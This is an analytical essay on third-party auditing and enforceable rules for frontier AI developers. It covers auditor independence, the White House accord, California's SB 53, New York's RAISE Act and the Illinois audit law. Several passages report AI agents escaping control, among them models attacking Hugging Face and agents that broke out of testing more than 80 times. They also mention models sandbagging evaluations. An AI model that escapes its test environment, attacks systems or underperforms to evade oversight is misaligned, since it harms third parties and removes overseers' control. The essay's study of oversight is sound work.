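Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, and Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen employee.

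Enron brought in well under 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Andersen, so the firm as a whole had a strong reason to protect its reputation. But the Houston partners who handled the account depended on it far more. A firm's concern for its reputation may not restrain individuals whose pay depends on satisfying a particular client.

Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as the investigation of Enron advanced. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but this was too late to save the firm. Andersen did eventually suffer for its damaged reputation, but only after Enron's investors had lost their money.

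Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It barred auditors of public companies from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required members of an audit team to wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the client. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. Companies still pay their own auditors, and Congress did not require them to change audit firms periodically, although three former chairmen of the commission had supported the idea.

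The PCAOB's inspectors review finished audits to check whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion. In 2025 they examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The table shows the share of inspected audits with the most serious kind of deficiency, in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for the opinion.

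| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Four largest US firms | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the networks | 76% | 58% |

More than two decades after Enron, inspectors found inadequate evidence behind nearly one in four of the audit opinions they checked. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so this rate does not describe auditing as a whole, and a deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. AI auditing is unlikely to start with a better record, because its methods are newer and fewer people have experience with it.

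The improvement in 2025 is large, but the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, told Jha that the board was still working to identify what caused it. Possible causes include better auditing and a change in what inspectors looked for. *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reported in June that Logothetis intended to revamp the inspection programme, which may make comparisons with later years even harder.

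### Changing who pays and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final approval from the government. They also want developers, donors, investors and insurers to pay for published assessments of audit quality. To check the audit of the 40-staff claim, an inspector could take the auditor's file, pick five servers and see whether the permissions she recorded support her conclusion. The inspector would need nearly the same access as the auditor, so the developer would have to trust one more group of outsiders with its secrets.

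Such a body would catch poor work without removing the reason for it. Other remedies act on the reason directly.

| Remedy | Threat it addresses | Main difficulty for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Few auditors to draw from, and some already work for a rival |
| Pooled fees | Dependence on one client's money | Somebody has to set the price and control the pool |
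| Cooling-off periods | Loyalty to a past employer, hopes of a future one | Many of the people who understand these systems come from the developers |
| Public inspection of auditors | Careless or dishonest work that readers cannot see | Inspectors need scarce skills and access to secrets |
| Audits by government staff | Fees and repeat business | Political pressure, slow hiring, and the government's own interest as a customer |

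Randomly assigning a new auditor every year would lose what the previous one had learned about the developer. That loss hardly mattered in Gujarat, where an auditor spent about a day at the plant on each visit, but a frontier auditor may need months to learn where a developer keeps copies of its weights. A body could instead assign an auditor at random for three or four years, during which the developer could object to a genuine conflict of interest but could not dismiss the auditor for being strict. The longer term would reduce independence a little, because people who work together for years become friendly.

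A developer's power to choose its auditor is probably a greater threat to independence than its money. If a developer pays a fixed fee to an auditor it cannot dismiss, the auditor has little to gain by pleasing it. But if the developer chose whom to admit, the auditor would worry about being let back in even if a charity paid for the whole audit. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a LessWrong post about New York's AI law, argues that letting developers pick assessors would reproduce the old biases even with rules on conflicts of interest. Gujarat's old system, in which plants picked from qualified auditors who were subject to rotation and decertification, fits that argument well.

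The European think tank interface points out that the cost of outside assessment is minimal for the few companies that spend millions or billions on training. A levy on these companies could fund audits without letting any of them choose which auditor is paid. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a single organisation to handle accreditation, funding and independence. This would be simpler than three separate bodies, but an organisation that both funds and accredits auditors might be slow to admit that it had accredited a bad one. Developers would also have to be kept off its board, or they would regain the influence that pooled funding was meant to remove.

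Cooling-off periods are easier to introduce because they don't require a new institution. Brundage and colleagues want them both for developers' staff who become auditors and for auditors who join developers. A rule could be narrower than a ban on employment. For example, a former OpenAI engineer might spend two years auditing other companies, or explain OpenAI's systems to an audit team without voting on its conclusion, an arrangement the heart associations' panels use. An assessor who starts job talks with a developer should leave its audit at once, because the job would be worth much more to her than an audit fee.

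### Private auditors or public ones

Governments hire slowly and struggle to recruit people who could work at a frontier developer. Private auditors can pay more, change their methods quickly and specialise. If several firms compete, one may find what another missed. Brundage and colleagues also argue that private auditing avoids depending entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. Governments are also not always neutral. The American testing centre has reportedly stopped publishing on leading American models at the administration's request. A ministry that relies on a model for its own work is also a customer, so its check on that model is closer to second-party than third-party assurance.

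Gujarat's experience supports the case for private auditing as well as the case against it. The state's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because government inspection seemed to have failed, with one regulator responsible for about 20,000 plants.

But a public inspectorate would not face that workload, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Government inspectors also have no client to lose, and a law can let them enter a building, demand records and question staff. If a company refuses a private auditor, she can only report the refusal. Government inspectors' security clearances would also help protect weights against foreign intelligence services, because the best information about how those services break in is usually classified. American nuclear plants already have resident inspectors from the regulator, and Bak-Coleman sees this model behind the current enthusiasm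 for embedded evaluators. Unlike the nuclear inspectors, who work for the government, the AI evaluators come at the developer's invitation.

Private auditing can be combined with public oversight, as it was in Gujarat's successful arrangement. Private auditors took the readings but did not depend on the plants for assignments or fees, a separate agency checked their work, and a public regulator could punish the plants. For AI, private firms could reasonably do most of the testing and record-checking, while a public body assigned them, inspected their files and kept a small team for questions involving classified intelligence. The public body would need protection from both ministers and developers, for example through a duty to publish its inspection results on a fixed schedule. Nobody has tried this combination on a frontier developer.

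### Whom the assessment protects

Even an honest auditor can carry out a badly designed assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a poorly built assessment system could miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than people. The companion survey, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy, 2026), lists eight factors that effective assessment requires and stresses that even experts struggle to build evaluations that measure what they are supposed to measure.

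Assessment could protect a company from liability. Suppose a law treated a favourable audit as proof of reasonable care, and a developer's AI agent then broke into a hospital's computers from a test environment that the audit never covered. The hospital might lose its lawsuit against the developer because of a report on a different part of the developer's business. Even though the audit was accurate, the public would have been better off without it.

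Audits can also shield established companies from competitors. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) mentions CDT's concern about "regulatory moats", rules that incumbents can afford and newcomers cannot. A million-dollar audit is a minor expense for OpenAI but could be a serious one for a start-up. Requiring audits only of the largest developers would reduce this problem. The article also reports CDT's worry that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. For example, a developer could pass a strict audit of how it secures its model weights while selling a product that wrongly flags people for fraud.

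Miranda Bogen, who heads the group's AI Governance Lab and once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, thinks outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The evidence from Gujarat supports her view, since the plants there faced fines or closure as well as more honest auditors.

### Too few auditors

Demand for auditors is growing faster than the supply of trained ones. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations, and some of them could not examine a developer's servers.

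The shortage is worse for some skills than for others. Ordinary security auditors could check the 40-staff claim after some training in how developers store and run models. Far fewer people can test whether a model is hiding an ability, or attack a network as a leading intelligence service would. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms form consortia or subcontract work they lack the skills to do. An accounting firm could run the audit and hire a group such as Irregular to carry out the attacks, although somebody would also have to check the subcontractor's independence.

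They also propose accreditation in tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities. A new firm could start by auditing access controls and only later be accredited to judge a model's behaviour. *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a 2024 report by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, warned that strict entry requirements could make the shortage worse. But loose requirements are risky too. In the PCAOB's 2025 inspections, the smaller American firms had a deficiency rate four times that of the four largest. Size may not be the cause, but most specialist AI assessors are small and new.

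A shortage of auditors could in principle make them more willing to challenge developers, since an auditor with a waiting list can more easily replace a lost client, but only if other developers will give them access. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist refused by two of them might lose much of her market, unless the law or a public body assigns her next audit.

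## What separates an enforceable rule from a policy statement

Suppose a developer promises that only 40 people can read a model's weights, and an independent auditor finds that 60 can. The auditor can report the discrepancy but can't revoke anyone's access. Whether anyone else can force the developer to act depends on the kind of promise it made. A policy statement is a published intention, and no one else can impose a consequence if the developer breaches it. An enforceable rule does let someone else impose a consequence, but it needs other parts too.

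### Six parts of an enforceable rule

An enforceable rule has six parts:

1. **A named duty-holder.** "The industry will protect its models" binds nobody, because each company can point to the others.
2. **A duty precise enough to breach.** It is hard to prove that a company failed to keep access "appropriately limited", but 60 people is clearly a breach of a limit of 40.
3. **A way for others to detect a breach.** This could be an outside audit, a duty to report incidents, or legal protection for employees who speak up.
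4. **A body with power to act.** A regulator or court can demand records and give orders without the company's consent.
5. **A consequence.** The body might fine the company, order it to stop a training run, or withdraw its licence.
6. **Limits on changing the duty.** A limit of 40 people is of little use if the developer can raise it to 400 the day before the audit.

A rule can fail because one part is missing. A large fine, for example, achieves little if hardly anyone looks for breaches. This lack of checking was part of the problem with New York City's law on hiring software.

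An insurer or a government buyer can write all six parts into a contract and end the contract if the developer breaks it, so the rule doesn't have to be a statute. An enforceable rule can still be unwise. For example, a regulator could strictly enforce the limit of 40 people at a company where ten would have been enough.

### When breaking a rule pays

Economists often treat compliance as a calculation. Let *c* be the chance that someone detects a breach and the company pays for it, *F* the penalty, and *G* what the company gains from the breach. The rule deters the company if

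*cF* > *G*

Suppose that limiting access to 40 people slows down research and costs the developer $5 million a year. If a breach has a 10% chance of leading to a penalty, the penalty must exceed $50 million to deter it. If a yearly audit raises that chance to 80%, a penalty above $6.25 million is enough. But if the law caps the penalty at $1 million, better detection can't deter the breach, because the company saves more than it is fined even when it is certain to be caught.

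Breaking a rule often costs a company more than the fine. A court order that halts training for a month could cost a frontier developer far more, and customers may leave. Many companies also obey laws whose fines they could easily afford, because their lawyers insist on it or their staff would object. But a manager whose bonus depends on a launch date may care little about a fine that the company pays.

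The calculation also fails for the largest harms, because no company can pay more than it owns. Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the insurance industry to underwrite, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A fine after such an incident would come too late to prevent the harm and be too small to cover it. Rules against catastrophes therefore need to cover precautions, such as the access list, that an inspector can check before anything goes wrong.

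### Frameworks that their authors can rewrite

Most frontier developers publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It identifies who must keep its promises, and some of those promises are precise. But unless a law or contract makes them binding, the company decides whether it has kept them and can change them at any time.

Developers have used this freedom. In 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before first applying its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. This matters for the 40-staff claim because the people who work with the weights are the best placed to steal them.

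Both changes may have been reasonable. Companies wrote these documents before anyone understood the dangers well, and a company that could never loosen a mistaken rule would probably write fewer rules. But when a company loosens a rule just before it would have applied, outsiders can't tell whether it is correcting a mistake or avoiding an inconvenience. A company could reduce that doubt by announcing changes well in advance, publishing its reasons, and keeping the old rule for any model already in training. It could also require approval from someone with no stake in the launch.

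### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made similar promises to the White House in 2023, were not among them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives the accord's formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies made four commitments:

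- They will adopt internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- They will give internal staff enough authority to oversee the models and keep them from hacking into other systems.
- They will work with an independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls work.
- They will set up a board committee to review the reports of the internal and external auditors.

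Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning its four steps into law "over time". Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing them. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools but did not name any members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

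The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five deadlines from the White House's statement. The last column of the table notes what each one leaves open.

| Deadline | Commitment | Left open |
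|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, and whether it can stop a training run |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, and when the work must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How high the minimum is |
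| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check compliance | What happens if the committee does not meet, or finds a breach |

The dates are an improvement because from January a company without an auditor will have missed a deadline it accepted in public, whereas in October it could always say it was working on it. The wording for the board meeting is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" hold it by the end of January, so a company that tried and failed would still have kept its commitment.

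The order of the deadlines is also awkward. The auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards are due, so she may at first have no criteria to judge against, and the eventual criteria will be the company's own. The board committee could hold its first review before the auditor has reported anything.

Outsiders may be able to confirm that a company has hired an auditor, but none of the five commitments requires the company to publish the auditor's findings. The accord gives no public body the power to act on a bad report, and a company that withdraws faces no stated penalty. The reported terms also focus on what models do rather than on preventing their theft, so a developer could meet every deadline while 400 people had access to its weights.

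### What became of the 2023 commitments

AI companies had made other voluntary promises to the White House before the accord. Seven companies made eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The third commitment was to protect unreleased model weights.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 and awarded a point for each indicator if they found enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

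The average score was 53%. Three indicators concerned model weights: cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and giving access only to staff who need it. The third is similar to the 40-staff claim.

| Company | All 30 indicators | Indicators on weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 2 of 3 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2 of 3 |
| Google | 77% | 1 of 3 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 2 of 3 |
| Amazon | 67% | 1 of 3 |
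| Meta | 67% | 0 of 3 |
| Ten other companies | 41% on average | 0 of 3 each |

The average score for weight security was 17%, the lowest of the eight commitments. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.) Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. The companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and a company may keep quiet about its defences for fear of helping thieves. Some of the zeros also mean little because a company that mostly builds on other companies' models has few weights to protect, and Meta published the weights of its main models. Some high scores mean little too. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated images and sound, many of them because they had no model that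 produced either.

The study also cannot show what the promises changed. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, and might have done the same without a promise. The safest conclusion is that after more than a year, outsiders could not confirm that most signatories had kept their promises on weight security. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no means of monitoring.

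No one seems to have scored the same promises again since then, so the figures cannot show how well the companies protect their weights now.

### California's SB 53

California, by contrast, gives legal force to promises that companies write for themselves. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires every large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It must also describe how the company secures its unreleased weights. If a developer's framework limits access to those weights to 40 people, the developer breaks the law by giving access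 to one more.

A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists three kinds of failure that can each cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity:

- It fails to publish or submit a required document.
- It makes a statement that the Act forbids, such as a false or misleading one about how it manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework.
- It breaks its own framework.

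The state's Attorney General enforces the Act in court. A developer can still change its framework, including by loosening a rule, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

SB 53 thus has all six parts, though some are weak, and detection may be the weakest. Developers must disclose the results of their risk assessments and the involvement of third-party evaluators "if any", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, so a company that used none can report that. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. Lawmakers dropped the requirement, but Illinois has since made audits mandatory.

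The bill lost other provisions before it became law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. According to a later analysis by the California Assembly, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, companies gained an exception for false statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and contractors lost whistleblower protection.

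Two of the cuts matter especially for security. Developers no longer have to publish their risk assessments of models they use only internally, and instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An internal model carried out most of July's attack on Hugging Face, and the public would have learned nothing about it from published assessments. Lawmakers also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so a developer must report the theft of its weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a thief copied a model and waited a year before using it, the developer would not have to tell the state during that year.

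The $1 million limit looks too low to meet the deterrence condition. A leading developer could easily lose more than that if following its framework delayed a launch by a week. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage, AVERI's co-founder, called the penalties relatively weak even compared with the EU's. However, the total penalty depends heavily on how a court would count violations. If 20 people had unauthorized access to the weights, the court might count one violation or 20.

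Industry critics made the opposite complaint. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law could squeeze out start-ups and lead to 50 different sets of state rules. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that it covers only models whose training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that most duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. His reply addresses the worry about start-ups fairly well but not the one about 50 sets of rules, although the states that have followed California so far have stayed close to its model.

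### A law that lets companies choose their rules

SB 53 specifies what a framework must cover but mostly lets the company decide how strict to be. This creates an incentive to promise less. A developer whose framework limits access to 40 named people can break the law by admitting one more. A rival that promises only to "restrict access to appropriate personnel" faces much less legal risk, even if its security is worse.

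*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a group led by Scott Singer, defends the basic design. The state trusts companies to choose their methods and disclose their evidence because they know the most about their models, and public bodies then verify their claims. Writing detailed rules too early might lock in bad ones, but waiting would leave the public exposed. A law that mainly produces evidence is meant to avoid both problems.

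According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover, and how to sort incident reports. It also recommends that the state strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. These are large gaps in the "verify" half of the design, and California can't easily close all of them by regulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an early draft would have let the Attorney General update the Act's key definitions directly. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature, with its first recommendations due by January 2027.

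The report's contributors are knowledgeable but not detached. One writer has since moved to the state's Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the group's analysis, which alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times.

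In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In it, the company committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier requires particular safeguards. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these models did not include any of the tiers.

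OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and it describes the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the newer document contains commitments. If it does, the missing tiers look like breaches. If it only describes existing practice in legal terms, OpenAI can argue that the assessments it published were enough. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not cover loss of control, so assessments under it can't make up for missing tiers for that risk. OpenAI might also have assigned the tiers without publishing them, in which case the question would be whether it had promised to publish them.

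The Midas Project found the problem by comparing public documents, which any careful reader could have done. SB 53 makes this kind of check more useful. Before 2026, a watchdog could only have embarrassed a company that ignored its own framework, but now it can point to a possible violation of law. However, the Midas Project could check only whether the tiers were listed. If OpenAI had published a "tier one" for loss of control, no reader could have told from the label whether it was justified.

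The accusation has not led to a public finding so far. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court accepted all three alleged breaches and counted each as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each of the four missing tiers in each of the three releases separately.

### California sues under older laws

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53, but does not cite SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case, because California's courts can treat a violation of another statute as unfair competition.

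The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under robust monitoring, while failing to follow its own internal policies. If the court agrees that these assurances misled people, OpenAI will face consequences for statements that no AI law required it to make. A policy statement can therefore gain some legal force once a company uses it to reassure customers. The same could happen with the White House accord if a signatory falsely announced that it had passed its audit. But such enforcement is slow and uncertain, and it punishes a company only for misdescribing its security, so a company can avoid much of the risk by promising less. The nuisance claim does not have this limitation, because it concerns the danger itself.

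The case also shows how much an enforcer depends on access to evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In response, OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. An auditor who already had the incident records could have spared the state much of this dispute.

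Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other non-profits have brought a broader case under the unfair competition law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that the companies keep building AI systems despite knowing they have no reliable way to control them, and they want a court order rather than damages. A court may find it hard to turn such a broad complaint into an order precise enough to enforce.

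### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the amended version takes effect in January 2027. Like California's SB 53, the amended Act requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the Act with the California and Illinois laws. All three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

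The New York and California laws differ mostly in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also creates an office inside its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, whereas the California Attorney General's lawyers have to handle AI cases alongside their other work.

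The higher penalty for repeated violations makes sense, because the first fine did not deter a company that commits a second violation. But $3 million is still small for a company of this size. The new office may matter more, because violations are more likely to be detected if its staff read every framework and ask about every missing tier. Like California, New York does not require outside audits.

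### The case for voluntary commitments

Companies can make voluntary commitments quickly, but they do not always act on them quickly. The White House accord needed no vote, and its signatories had agreed on dates within ten weeks. Legislation has been slower. California's governor vetoed the predecessor of SB 53 in 2024, and Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI bill even though OpenAI and Anthropic support one. If models are becoming dangerous within months, an imperfect promise now may be worth more than a good law in 2029. But more than a year after the first White House commitments, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point for weight security.

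Flexibility is another advantage of voluntary measures. Wang and colleagues accept that these measures let companies try different methods, focus on something other than legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different laws. A company may also speak more openly about its failures if no regulator will use the admission against it. Still, SB 53 shows that a law can leave companies considerable room to choose their methods while requiring them to follow the ones they choose.

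The best argument for delaying binding rules is that nobody yet knows what good rules would look like. For instance, researchers disagree about how to detect a model that deliberately underperforms in tests. A statute that required today's method could force companies to run a useless test for years and let them count it as compliance. This is a strong argument against detailed rules on model behaviour, but a much weaker one against rules on security. Companies in many industries already know how to list who can open a file, close the accounts of people who leave, and keep logs that staff can't alter. Lawmakers could make these duties binding now and leave newer kinds of testing to voluntary trials.

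Goodwill alone can't overcome competitive pressure. A developer that spends three months rebuilding its defences may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule that binds both removes that disadvantage, so even a careful company may prefer law to promises. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its models had attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the Act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may have been sincere, or an attempt to shape a law that was likely to become stricter anyway. Either way, a stricter Act would also bind OpenAI's rivals.

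Promises can also do harm by making a problem look solved. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Legislators may then put off a law, and customers may stop asking questions. Defenders can reply that voluntary steps often become the basis for legislation, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as "a start".

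Whether the White House accord becomes an enforceable rule depends partly on how much evidence the companies publish. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they have done on each commitment six months after making it, which for the accord would be the end of March 2027. A useful report would name the auditor, state the criteria and the access she had, and quote her conclusion.

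## Laws that require or license outside audits of AI

The White House accord lets six companies decide who is fit to audit them. Illinois law requires the largest developers to have an outside audit every year. California has so far regulated the auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. The European Union requires outside certification for a small class of AI systems. For the most capable models, it relies on a voluntary code backed by a regulator that can impose large fines.

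### Who is covered in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone outside government who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Only large frontier developers need an audit. These are frontier developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

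A company's revenue is an imperfect measure of how dangerous its models are. Under a revenue threshold, a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and trained a very capable model would not need an audit if it had no revenue.

The state will start identifying the companies a year earlier. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The agency publishes a list of the companies that have filed and divides the cost of running the law among them.

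From 2028 each of these companies must also publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it, much as California already requires under SB 53. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". If the framework limits access to 40 named staff, for example, the auditor must consider whether the company kept to that limit.

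The audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which contains the duties on frameworks, reports about new models and truthful statements. It does not cover Section 15, on reporting serious incidents, or Section 20, on protecting whistleblowers. An auditor could therefore give a favourable report to a company that had failed to tell the state about an incident, unless the company had promised in its own framework to report such incidents.

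### Choosing an auditor under the Act

The developer picks the auditor, and no public body has to approve the choice. The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could meet that test by subcontracting to a specialist group. The Act has no equivalent requirement for security expertise, so it does not expressly require anyone on the audit team to know how to trace copies of a weight file.

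Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". For company accounts, that phrase refers to a settled body of rules, but no such rules exist yet for frontier AI. Until they do, two competent auditors could do very different amounts of work and both plausibly claim to have complied.

The Act prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. It does not define a financial interest. Shares clearly count, but a court might have to decide whether a large consulting contract does. The Act sets no cooling-off period, does not require companies to change auditors, and does not forbid an auditor to negotiate for a job with the client. The report must disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone involved, so readers can at least take them into account.

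### What the auditor sees and reports

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. This is a large improvement on the private contracts that evaluators now sign, because a developer that refuses can be breaking the law. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, take no copies and keep what she learns confidential. It may also restrict her note-taking, which could make it hard for her to show later how she reached her conclusion.

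The Act leaves some doubt about access to people and live systems. An auditor checking the 40 names needs to export permissions and talk to engineers, but a company might argue that "materials" means only documents. The Act also has no procedure for settling disputes over what is reasonably necessary. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without enough evidence did not meet the law's requirements, but only in court and after the audit.

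The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- the people who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest;
- the method used and the kinds of information reviewed;
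- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The assessment of internal controls may be the most useful part for security, because the auditor must examine how the company carries out its promises. But the Act does not set a level of assurance, so a conclusion based on interviews and a few documents could appear under the same heading as one based on six months of logs. Only someone who read the methods section carefully would notice the difference.

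The Act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, although a developer must retain an auditor every year. A company that hired an auditor in December 2028 could receive its first report well into 2029.

### Redactions in the state's copy

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It sends the redacted copy to the state agency and the Attorney General. They may request access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact that version too.

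A developer may redact the report only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

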